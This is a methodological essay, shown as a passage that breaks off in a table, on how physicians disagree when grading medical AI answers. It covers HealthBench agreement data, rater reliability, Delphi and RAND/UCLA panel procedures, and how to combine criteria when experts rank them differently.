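Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, classify disagreement by its statistical pattern. They use "bias" for errors that lean in one direction on average, and "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, apply their categories to medicine:

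- System noise is all the variation between professionals who judge the same case. It consists of level noise and pattern noise.
- Level noise is a difference in average strictness. One physician might fail 30% of all fever answers and another 15%.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Some of it is stable: the emergency physician may always be hard on answers that bury the warning signs.
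- Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences such as fatigue or a rushed clinic.

Only occasion noise is plain inconsistency. The two doctors' dispute over giving a dose before knowing the patient's weight would count as stable pattern noise, although both have good reasons for their views. Calling their disagreement "unwanted" assumes that everyone should reach the same verdict, which is reasonable for a dose calculation but much less so for a choice between values.

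Occasion noise can be large. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 cases at different times. In 12 of them, at least a fifth of the answers changed. Pathologists are more consistent when the case is clear. According to research cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread slides after six months agreed with their own first reading 92% of the time on invasive cancers, but only 53% on benign samples with abnormal cells. A physician who regrades AI answers about fever will probably also change her mind mostly about the borderline ones.

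### What divides HealthBench's physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the sources of the 22.5% disagreement rate mentioned earlier, using 60,896 verdicts by 186 HealthBench physicians. In their analysis, a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Their statistical model divides the variation in verdicts into three parts:

| Part | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
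| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 81.8% |

The 2.4% is level noise, which is small because few HealthBench physicians are harsh or generous about everything. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A project would therefore gain very little by finding and replacing strict graders.

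Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, and conclude that most disagreement is specific to the case. But their model has no term for the case. If physicians unanimously passed the good answers and failed the bad ones, the variation in their verdicts would also be counted in the residual, even though nobody had disagreed.

By a rough calculation, the 81.8% residual overstates disagreement between physicians, although disagreement still makes up most of it. With a pass rate of 77%, the variance of the verdicts is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Two physicians who grade the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, which is 62% of the total. The other 38% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree on. The choice of criterion explains at most 15.8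 points of that 38, so at least 22 of the residual's 81.8 points are real differences between answers.

The most useful result concerns missing information. For part of the data, a separate group of physicians had already marked what kind of uncertainty each prompt contained:

| Prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
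| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). Physicians who do not know the right treatment can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is mixed, but they find it harder to agree when each has to guess what the patient left out. Splits were also common in two HealthBench themes that fit the fever message, seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%).

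Repairing the test messages should come before blaming the physicians, but it will not remove most of the disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The vague prompts may also differ from the clear ones in other ways, such as which criteria the physicians had to apply. Still, preference data offers similar evidence. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the reasons annotators preferred different answers and traced most disagreements to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style, not random error.

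Better wording appears to help even less in HealthBench, where value-laden language in the criteria explained about 1% of the variation in splits. But the analysis covers only the 34 general "consensus" criteria, so it is weak evidence about criteria written for a single case. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares the two kinds, using ten scenarios that two patient actors each completed and rated. Case-specific rubrics ranked the physicians and AI systems fairly consistently, while general items such as explaining information clearly had poor reliability. The comparison used few scenarios, and the raters were actors rather than physicians, but the result favours criteria that mention specifics such as wet nappies over those that require "appropriate safety advice".

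### How other panels compare

Several other panels did tasks that resemble parts of rubric writing and grading. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians mark errors in chains of medical reasoning. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Eight physicians tagged how each option affected four values, such as the patient's autonomy, and 25 physicians chose between the options. For ClinConsensus, the Chinese test described earlier, Zheng and colleagues compared 90 physicians, mostly residents, with a more senior group of 45 on 82,500 matched verdicts.

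| Panel | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MedPRMBench | Mark a reasoning step as right or wrong | 84.7%, kappa 0.691 |
| ClinConsensus | Decide whether an answer meets a criterion | Macro-F1 0.706 to 0.837, depending on the model |
| Chandak and colleagues, tagging | Say whether an option promotes, violates or does not affect a value | 59.0%, alpha 0.527 |
| HealthBench | Decide whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5%, roughly 0.38 after correcting for chance |
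| Chandak and colleagues, choosing | Choose between two defensible options | Kappa 0.244 |

Macro-F1 averages how well two sets of verdicts match on passes and on fails, without correcting for chance. Both ClinConsensus groups passed slightly more than half of what they graded, so the average macro-F1 of 0.772 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.54.

Agreement seems to be highest when experts look for errors and lowest when they choose between values, but the design of the studies exaggerates the difference. Both MedPRMBench physicians saw the same software-proposed error labels, and a label they accepted counted as their own. They may have agreed partly because they deferred to the same suggestions, as crowdworkers did when they saw GPT-4's labels. To study choices between values, Chandak and colleagues selected dilemmas in which physicians could reasonably choose either option, which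 made disagreement more likely.

When physicians disagreed about how an option affected a value, 83% of the time one of them thought it had no effect. Rarely did one think the option supported the value while another thought it went against it. Yet in 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the 25 physicians chose the same option. Missing information is unlikely to explain these splits, because the physicians had all read the same facts, including the patient's or family's wishes. Different priorities are a better explanation, although only 11 of the 25 showed a statistically clear preference among the four values. Each physician also answered each dilemma only once, so some of the variation may be inconsistency.

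In ClinConsensus, agreement among physicians varied depending on which model's answers they graded, even though the cases and criteria stayed the same. Different physicians graded different models, which may explain part of this. But Zheng and colleagues found that low-agreement answers were often plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. An example would be "Keep an eye on him and call if you're worried." Physicians can disagree about whether to give credit for the implied warning, so the criterion should state whether it counts.

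### How many raters are enough

The remedy for inconsistency is to average several people's verdicts, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how many people that takes:

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things graded. By the rough calculation above, r is 0.38 for HealthBench. It was 0.269 for the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study.

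| Raters | HealthBench physicians (rough) | Psychiatrists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Jafari and colleagues use guidelines under which reliability below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. The reliability of a single HealthBench physician is just under 0.40, while five together reach the excellent range. Most HealthBench cases in this dataset had only two graders, which gives a reliability of about 0.55. The first few extra raters improve reliability most, so three to five is a sensible number for reference verdicts used to check a judge.

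These figures are approximate because they treat all of HealthBench's criteria alike, although physicians surely agree more on some than on others. They also describe a verdict on one criterion for one answer. A total over many criteria and answers is usually more reliable, so a project that needs only an average score for a model can use fewer raters.

Averaging reduces the effect of inconsistency because random errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but it doesn't resolve a split over values. Suppose half of all physicians would fail any answer that gives a dose before asking for the patient's weight, and the other half would pass it. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, six physicians would give such an answer an average score of about 0.5, and 600 would give it 0.5 more precisely. If the project recruited twice as many physicians who insist on the weight as physicians who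 don't, the average would fall to 0.33 without any change in the answer.

Reliability calculated with the formula would still rise in that case, because another panel recruited in the same way would produce the same mixture. High reliability means only that the average is repeatable, and it may represent a view that no physician holds. When one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, the average is 3, the same as for a reply that both consider mediocre. The project should therefore keep the individual verdicts and check whether the same people take the same side each time. If they do, the project needs to decide explicitly whose standard applies, because adding raters will not settle that question.

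Using a language model as the judge can hide the disagreement even more thoroughly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models grade the Thai exam answers, and 22 gave the disputed answers scores equal or close to those of the two lenient examiners. None consistently matched the strict examiner. A developer who picks the model that agrees best with the panel's average will tend to get one that follows the majority's reading. The model will then apply that reading to every answer, with no sign that a qualified examiner disagreed.

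## Reaching agreement with a Delphi panel

When the physicians disagree, somebody has to decide which of their criteria go into the rubric. In a meeting, whoever talks most or is most senior may settle the matter. The Delphi method instead uses a series of anonymous questionnaires. After each one, the organisers show the experts how the whole group answered, often with the reasons people gave, and the experts can then revise their answers.

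Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains the purpose of its three main features. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback, where the organisers decide what passes between the experts, cuts out talk that serves people's own interests more than the problem. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the exercise can end without anyone having to give in.

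In the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles adapted Delphi for medicine. In their version, the RAND/UCLA method, panelists receive a summary of the research, rate privately, meet once, and then rate privately again. They rate how well a treatment suits a certain kind of patient, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and they don't have to agree. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, contrast this with the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, which kept a panel in closed session until it agreed and often ended with the "lowest common denominator". Their article promotes a panel service that draws on RAND's method, so the comparison is not neutral, but requiring agreement does carry this risk. If the fever panel had to agree about the child's weight, it might settle on "gives safe dosing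 advice", which every physician could accept but which is too vague for any judge to apply consistently.

### Running the panel

RAND panels usually have nine members from a mix of backgrounds, so that no specialty dominates. Larger groups are more accurate on average. When Dalkey combined people's answers into artificial groups of different sizes, the error was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. But a panel of nine is small enough to hold a discussion. For the fever rubric, suppose the project adds a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a second advice-line doctor to the original six physicians, making nine.

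In the classic method, the first questionnaire is open-ended. Each panellist lists criteria without seeing anyone else's, and can draw on their interview and the outputs they have graded. The organisers merge duplicates and send back a single list. They should keep any criterion that only one person proposed, because it may be the tacit knowledge that the interviews were meant to find.

RAND/UCLA panels skip this round, and research staff write the list from published studies instead. This saves time, but panellists are less likely to think of something new, and the list can favour certain views. In *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, Pincus, Miles and colleagues (2011) took criteria for judging medical research from published papers, then invited researchers who had written such papers to rate them. To reduce the bias, they also recruited researchers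 whose work had not supplied any of the criteria.

Next, each panellist privately rates every criterion from 1 to 9. On the fever panel, 1 could mean that the criterion would make the grades worse, 5 that it would make little difference, and 9 that the rubric would be unsafe without it. Panellists also write a sentence explaining any very high or very low rating.

The organisers then send each panellist a sheet with their own rating, everyone else's ratings without names, and the reasons. In a RAND/UCLA panel, the members meet at this point, and a moderator leads a discussion of the items they disagreed on. A good moderator asks the whole group whether they had different patients in mind, rather than making the person with the unusual rating defend it. Suppose the ratings for "tells the parent to see a doctor today" run from 2 to 9. The discussion might reveal that the low raters pictured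 a child who was drinking and playing, while the high raters pictured one who was refusing drinks. The panel could then split the criterion in two and agree on both parts. After the discussion, everyone rates the whole list again in private and may keep their original ratings.

The organisers need to fix the stopping rule before the first rating. Muñoz Olivar, Gómez Quintero and colleagues (2026) did this with a panel of Colombian experts in *Indicators for palliative care integration in primary health care*. They planned two rounds and accepted an indicator if at least 70% of the experts gave it 7 or more out of 10 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than 2 points. Without such a rule, organisers can keep adding rounds until they get the agreement they want, which they probably will, because feedback draws ratings together. Organisers should also report how many experts leave,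 because if those who leave are tired of being in the minority, agreement rises without anyone changing their mind. Muñoz Olivar and colleagues began with 27 experts and finished with 23.

Panels can work through long lists. In *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996), Dutch heart specialists rated 1,126 types of case in two rounds, and the physicians in *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* scored 2,894. But those lists mostly combine the same few facts about a patient, so they are quicker to rate than unrelated criteria. A panel could hardly rate all 48,562 HealthBench criteria. Delphi is better suited to criteria that recur across many prompts, such as HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, where one bad decision would affect thousands of grades.

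### The disagreement index

The RAND/UCLA method summarises the ratings of each item with a median and a measure of spread. A median of 7 to 9 counts as support, 4 to 6 as uncertainty and 1 to 3 as rejection. If the ratings are too spread out, the item counts as uncertain whatever its median.

To measure the spread, the organisers line up the ratings from lowest to highest and find the 30th and 70th percentiles, which enclose the middle 40% of the panel. They then compare the distance between these points with the largest distance that the method tolerates. Pincus and colleagues call the result the disagreement index:

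disagreement index = (70th percentile − 30th percentile) ÷ (2.35 + 1.5 × distance of their midpoint from 5)

An index above 1 means the panel disagrees. If the ratings centre on 5, the limit is a spread of 2.35 points, and it rises by 1.5 for every point the centre moves away from 5. For example, ratings spread from 5 to 9 differ mostly in enthusiasm and give an index of 0.75. A spread from 3 to 7 is just as wide, but it runs from rejection to support and gives an index of 1.7.

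The fever panel might rate two of its criteria like this:

| | Asks which medicine and strength the parent has | Gives no dose until the parent has supplied the child's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
| Median | 8 | 5 |
| 30th percentile | 7 | 2.4 |
| 70th percentile | 8 | 7.6 |
| Spread between them | 1 | 5.2 |
| Distance of midpoint from 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
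| Largest tolerated spread | 6.1 | 2.35 |
| Disagreement index | 0.16 | 2.2 |

With nine ratings, the 30th percentile lies four tenths of the way from the third rating to the fourth, and the 70th lies six tenths of the way from the sixth to the seventh.

The panel was divided on the criterion about the child's weight. Four panellists rejected it, four supported it, and one gave it a 5. The median of 5 could be mistaken for indifference, but the index of 2.2 makes the split obvious. The index does not show which side is right, and another round of ratings is unlikely to settle a dispute this deep.

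The index of 0.16 for the other criterion is harder to interpret. Seven panellists support the criterion, but two rated it 2 and 3. Suppose these two are the advice-line doctors, who know that parents often guess the strength of a medicine when asked. The index excludes the lowest 30% of the panel's ratings, so it would still be 0.16 if both doctors had given a 1 or both had given a 7. Yet their objection could improve the criterion, for instance if the organisers changed it to pass answers that give the dose for each common strength. The organisers should therefore read the reasons behind low ratings even when the index is close to zero.

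### Arbitrary thresholds

The constants in the formula are the values that best reproduce an older RAND rule, as Pincus and colleagues explain, and do not come from a theory of what agreement is. Under that rule, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate an item from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. The index smooths this rule and extends it to panels of other sizes.

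Some projects use a stricter rule for agreement than the original one. For *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, Fons-Martinez, Ferrer-Albero and Diez-Domingo (2021) had 14 people, including patients, researchers and a regulator, rate 53 recommendations on informed consent in medical studies. They required positive agreement, not just the absence of disagreement. For a panel of nine, this means at most two ratings can fall outside the third of the scale that contains the median. After two rounds, 11 recommendations were still "uncertain" under this rule, while all 53 would have counted as "appropriate" under the original rule.

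The next table shows whether a criterion passes each of four rules, given three sets of ratings that each have a median of 7 or 8. Muñoz Olivar and colleagues used a 10-point scale, but the table applies their rule to a 9-point one.

| Ratings | Older RAND rule | Index no higher than 1 | Fons-Martinez and colleagues | Muñoz Olivar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
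| 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The top two rows differ in only one panellist's rating, which changes from 7 to 2, but this reverses the result under three of the four rules. The index rises only to 0.79, although a third of the panel now rejects the criterion. In the bottom row nobody rejects it, but three people give it middling ratings, and the two stricter rules exclude it.

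Real panels produce such borderline cases. Pincus and colleagues' panel rated 13 criteria in its first stage, and four of them had an index of 0.97, just inside the limit. In the next stage, a proposal to report certain results only if they were large enough to change treatment had an index of 1.09, which counts as disagreement. The panellists' comments showed their view much more clearly than the index did. Ten wrote that researchers must always report these results, while one agreed with the proposal and left no comment.

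A project can reduce the harm from an arbitrary threshold by using it to choose what to discuss. Fons-Martinez and colleagues found their strict rule useful for this because it sent 19 recommendations to the meeting. They kept the 11 that were still uncertain afterwards, most in revised form. The fever panel could do the same and publish all its ratings with the final rubric, so that anyone who prefers another threshold can apply it.

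### Evidence on accuracy

Dalkey tested Delphi in 1968 on students, mostly from UCLA. He asked them questions whose answers they could estimate but would not know, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. He could then check whether each group's median had moved closer to the truth.

| Between the first and second answers | Questions | Closer to the truth | No change | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
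| People saw the group's median and the range of its middle half | 220 | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| People had a day to reconsider, without feedback | 20 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| People had half an hour to reconsider, without feedback | 20 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

When the median changed after feedback, it improved 64% of the time. The gains were modest overall, since feedback left the median unchanged or made it worse on well over half of the questions. Time to reconsider without feedback did not help.

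Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students took turns using each method on 20 questions. The questionnaire answer was more accurate on 13 and the discussion answer on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's answers, revised their own, and then talked in groups of two or three. The feedback improved the median answer on eight questions and worsened it on four, while the discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

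A later review of experiments on the method, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), reached a similar conclusion. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so the benefit may come from structure in general rather than from Delphi specifically.

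Dalkey's explanation of the improvement matters when using the method on criteria. He found that people who kept their first answer were, on average, closer to the truth than people who changed. Suppose the true answer is 100. Half the group keeps answers that average 120, and the other half starts at an average of 200, so the whole group averages 160. If everyone in the second half moves to 160, the group's average falls to 140, which is closer to the truth, although nobody has learned anything about the question except what the others think.

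A Delphi panel moves closer to the truth only if the people who hold firm tend to know more than those who change their answers. On the fever panel, a physician might hold firm because she has seen an overdose, or because she dislikes changing her mind. Nobody can check which group was nearer the truth, since there is no reference list of correct criteria for an answer about fever. Some criteria rest on facts, such as how much paracetamol is safe for a child of a given weight. But whether an answer should leave out the dose until the user gives the child's weight is largely a question of values, and nearly all the evidence on accuracy concerns questions of fact.

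Dalkey recognised this limit and suggested three signs that a panel judging values might be estimating something real. The ratings should form a reasonable pattern and not be spread evenly or gathered at both ends of the scale, they should converge after feedback, and two similar panels should reach similar results. The ratings for withholding a dose lack the first sign because they gather at both ends. The second sign is weak evidence because people also converge for reasons unrelated to being right.

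### Persuasion or conformity

A common objection to Delphi is that panellists move toward the median because it is the median. Anonymity protects them from a domineering colleague, but they can still see from the feedback that they are in the minority. Dalkey's data support the objection: how much people changed their answers depended mostly on their distance from the group's median and only slightly on their distance from the truth. Agreement also grew faster than accuracy, so for the same amount of spread, a group's error was larger in the second round than in the first.

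Final ratings exaggerate how well a panel agrees, so organisers should report the first round as well. Muñoz Olivar and colleagues reported both rounds. The average share of experts who gave an indicator at least 7 for validity rose from 62% in the first to 71% in the second. Between rounds, for each indicator without consensus, experts saw their own rating, the most common rating and the percentage of experts who had chosen it. This kind of feedback shows people what the majority thinks but gives them no argument for it, so we cannot tell how much of the increase was due to persuasion.

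Sharing panellists' reasons ought to help. The children's nurse might raise her rating of the criterion about drinking from 4 to 8 because she read that refusing drinks can be an early sign of dehydration, which would be a good use of the panel's knowledge. But she might make the same change because seven other people gave an 8, in which case the panel would lose an independent opinion and the ratings wouldn't show the difference.

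The experiments on sharing reasons are not encouraging, though. Dalkey asked people with unusual answers to write down their reasons, then gave the group a summary along with the median. This group improved no more than a comparison group that saw only the numbers. In an earlier experiment that also used reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. Rowe and Wright got a more hopeful result in 1996, when they had people revise forecasts after seeing reasons, averages or nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to be improvements.

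Dalkey's students had little to offer one another except guesses. He suggested that adding more opinions might soon stop helping, but that "hard information" might work better. Physicians can cite a guideline, a dosing table or a case they have seen, so their reasons should be more useful than the students' guesses. This is plausible but untested for rubric criteria. It suggests asking panellists for evidence as well as opinions.

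The organisers can influence the panel too. When Fons-Martinez and colleagues' panel met, the team that had written the recommendations explained the thinking behind each one, and the number rated "appropriate" then rose from 34 to 42. Some panellists had probably misunderstood the wording, but hearing authors defend their own work also puts pressure on panellists to agree. For the fever rubric, it would be better if the moderator had not written any of the criteria.

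The organisers can also check for conformity directly. They could show panellists each other's reasons first, and reveal the group's ratings only after panellists have had a chance to revise their own. They could also ask everyone who changes a rating to name the reason that convinced them. If most can't name one, the new agreement deserves little weight.

### Whether another panel would agree

Dalkey's third test, whether similar panels reach similar results, does not require a correct answer, and researchers have carried it out on a large scale. For *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) set up three separate panels of nine for operations to restore blood flow to the heart and three more for hysterectomy (removal of the womb). They drew the members at random from lists of experts nominated by medical societies. The three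 panels for each procedure rated the same set of cases using the RAND/UCLA method.

| What the panels judged | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Whether heart surgery was inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Whether heart surgery was necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Whether hysterectomy was inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Agreement between the heart panels was about 95%, but kappa was only 0.52 because the panels seldom judged surgery to be inappropriate. They were far more consistent about when surgery was necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it. If the same holds for rubrics, two panels would probably agree on the few things an answer must contain and differ more over what it should avoid, but that is a guess based on one kind of operation.

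Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to real patients' records. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, which presumably means that the strictest panel's figure was twice the most lenient panel's. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They call the method "far from perfect" and consider it useful for comparing groups of patients, but warn against relying on it alone to decide how to treat an individual. The same caution seems right for rubrics. A panel's criteria may be good enough to compare two models across thousands of answers even if another panel would have graded many of them differently.

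The researchers had deliberately made these panels similar. Changing the mix of people matters more. Coulter and colleagues report that practitioners who perform spinal manipulation rated it appropriate for more conditions than a mixed panel did. Muñoz Olivar and colleagues divided their experts into two groups by qualifications, publications, reputation and experience, and found that the groups prioritized partly different indicators. The cut-off between the groups was a judgment call, and with only 23 experts the differences are uncertain, but pooling the ratings would have hidden them.

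The fever panel's result could therefore depend on the decision to add a second advice-line doctor instead of a second emergency physician. The organisers should decide the mix of professions before they know anyone's views, ideally draw names at random from a longer list, as Shekelle and colleagues did, and report each profession's ratings separately. Meeting in person seems to matter less. In medicine, mail-only panels have agreed with in-person panels about as well as two ordinary panels agree with each other. RAND publishes guidance on running Delphi panels, with a checklist for judging the quality of a finished study.

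### Delphi criteria for grading a chatbot

In *LLM-Mini-CEX*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) used Delphi to write criteria for medical chatbots. They started from the mini clinical evaluation exercise, a form for assessing how doctors deal with real patients, and removed items for tasks a chatbot cannot perform, such as physical examinations. A panel of 34 doctors revised the rest over three rounds, reducing 30 items to 26. Three of these are overall grades, and the other 23 are criteria such as avoiding medical jargon, showing empathy and providing an accurate diagnosis.

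In most rounds, the doctors' comments led mainly to clearer wording. For example, a vague item about asking relevant questions became a list that included the cause of the illness, when the symptoms occur and what makes them worse. A later round added previous operations and family history. These changes are useful because vague wording is one of the sources of disagreement that a panel can remove.

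Shi and colleagues then used ChatGPT as a judge and compared its verdicts with experts' on 500 conversations. It matched the experts every time on whether the chatbot showed empathy, but only 57.6% of the time on whether the diagnosis was accurate and 31.2% on whether the explanation of the treatment was accurate. It matched them 87% of the time on whether the chatbot responded properly to emergencies, but that rate alone doesn't reveal a serious fault in the judge. The detailed figures imply that the experts passed only seven of the 72 conversations that the judge passed.

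A current model would do much better than the ChatGPT of 2023, but the wording would still cause trouble because a judge applying "provides an accurate diagnosis" has to work out what the diagnosis is. Even if every doctor on a panel agrees that accuracy is important, their agreement adds almost nothing to the rubric. Muñoz Olivar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking for separate ratings of relevance, feasibility and validity. In the final round, an average of 85% of their experts rated an indicator at least 7 for relevance, but only 72% did so for feasibility and 71% for validity. The fever panel could likewise rate each criterion separately for importance and for whether two strangers would apply it in the same way.

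Shi and colleagues also asked the doctors how familiar they were with the subject and dropped those who rated themselves as only generally familiar or less. Dalkey tried something similar and found that people who rated themselves highly were no more accurate than the whole group. The group's average confidence on each question was more useful, because answers tended to be more accurate when it was high. On this evidence, a panel should ask its members how sure they are of each rating and look again at criteria with low average confidence, but it should not remove members who rate their own familiarity low.

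Language models can also help to run a panel by merging overlapping suggestions and summarising reasons. These tasks make up much of the organisers' work, and a model can do in minutes what might otherwise take days between rounds. The main risk is that the summary loses unusual points. For example, a model might summarise "parents guess the strength when you ask" as "some panellists had concerns about usability", which omits the only detail that could change anyone's mind. Each panellist should therefore check that the summary still contains their point, and the summary should link directly to the original comments.

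Using models as panellists is much harder to justify. A model can produce a plausible rating and a fluent reason for every criterion, but it has no experience of taking calls from parents. Its ratings could also shift the panel's median, and so change the feedback that influences the other panellists. The crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions moved a long way toward them. If an organiser wants a model's ideas, it would be safer to add them to the list after the experts' open round, label them as a model's, and let only people rate them.

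### Negotiating criteria in the open

Some teams would rather argue about criteria together than fill in anonymous forms. *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built for them after interviews with ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. In these teams, one person usually had the final say over which criteria the judge would apply, often a developer or project leader rather than an expert in the field. One interviewee recalled that the developers "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Experts wanted to discuss difficult cases with colleagues, but two also asked for time to think alone first.

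In MultEval, an expert who dislikes a criterion opens a private copy, rewords it and runs the judge on sample outputs to see which verdicts change. They then propose the new wording, with examples attached. Colleagues can test it, comment and vote, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The program can sort the outputs so that very different ones come first, which should expose disagreements sooner. It also records who made each change to a criterion and that person's role.

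This fills a gap in Delphi, whose panellists rate a criterion without seeing how it affects which answers pass. An advice-line doctor could show that a stricter wording fails 12 more answers and let her colleagues judge whether those answers should fail. But the team loses anonymity. Everyone can see who made each proposal, so a junior doctor may hesitate to vote against one from the head of paediatrics. The administrator's power is at least visible, unlike in some of the teams that Chiang and colleagues interviewed.

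MultEval also labels each proposal with a type of disagreement, taken from a theory of how groups reach consensus:

| Type | In the fever case |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "Promptly" means within the hour to one physician and today to another |
| Mental model | One physician expects the judge to accept an implied warning, and another expects it to fail one |
| Information | Only the advice-line doctors know how often parents guess the strength of a medicine |
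| Goals | One physician mainly wants to prevent overdoses, and another to prevent needless trips to hospital |
| Taste | Two physicians want answers to be both complete and short, but rank these qualities differently |

These types need different remedies, as do the sources of disagreement between graders. Differences in taste often turn into conflicts over how much weight to give each criterion, and resolving those conflicts requires a rule for combining the criteria.

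Identifying the type is difficult, however. When two of the researchers independently labelled 40 proposed changes, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals, and close to zero for the other three types. They discussed the cases until they agreed, then compared a language model's labels with the agreed labels. The model's alpha ranged from 0.23 for meaning to 0.61 for information. Chiang and colleagues regard this as a positive validation, which seems generous, especially as another language model had written the 40 proposals. Users can correct a label they disagree with, and the labels are probably most useful as a way to start the conversation.

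For their case study, Chiang and colleagues gave MultEval to four teaching experts who had already evaluated a chatbot together. The experts each spent ten minutes writing criteria alone and then had 30 minutes to build a shared set. They spent the first ten of those minutes on a video call, comparing their lists and agreeing on a vocabulary. When they turned to MultEval, they had little left to dispute. The administrator said that "once somebody submitted a proposal, I just accepted it". The experts' main difficulty was deciding how specific to make each criterion.

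The experts credited this early conversation with making the rest of the work efficient, and it probably did. But the study hardly tested MultEval's features for handling conflict, because these four colleagues from one university rarely disagreed. A paediatrician and an advice-line doctor who disagree about when to give a dose would be a harder test. A project could also combine the two approaches. Experts would discuss the criteria openly to improve the wording, and rate them privately before and after the discussion to decide which to keep. This would give them the time alone that some of Chiang and colleagues' interviewees wanted, and a junior doctor could still anonymously reject a criterion that the head of paediatrics favours.

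## Combining criteria when experts rank them differently

A panel can agree on every criterion in a rubric and still disagree about which answers should pass. Suppose a reply to the parent is fit to send only if its dosing advice is safe and its warning signs are easy to find. The whole panel accepts both criteria and the rule that a reply must meet both. Three panellists then grade the same reply:

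| | Dosing advice is safe | Warning signs are easy to find | Reply is fit to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Family doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Children's nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority passes the reply on each criterion, so under its own rule the panel should send it, but a majority of panellists would not. The panel's collective judgments are inconsistent even though each panellist's are consistent.

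The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox in 1986. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) retells Kornhauser and Sager's example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. It also presents a theorem about procedures that accept any combination of consistent opinions, count everyone equally, and decide each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Any such procedure will sometimes give incomplete or contradictory results.

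### Voting on the criteria or on the answer

The panel can avoid the paradox in two ways. In the premise-based procedure, it votes on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results, so the reply above passes. This gives a reason for every verdict, but the panel may approve a reply that most of its members would reject. In the conclusion-based procedure, the panel votes only on whether to send the reply, so the reply fails. This respects the majority's verdict but leaves no shared explanation of what was wrong that a judge could apply to the next reply.

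List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, compares how often each procedure gets the facts right. In one of his examples, each person has a 65% chance of judging each criterion correctly, and these judgments are independent. If a reply meets both criteria, one person has only a 42% chance of seeing that it does (0.65 × 0.65). For a panel of nine, the same assumptions give these results:

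| The reply actually meets | Passes if the panel votes on each criterion | Passes if the panel votes on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 69% | 32% |
| Only one criterion | 14% | 3% |

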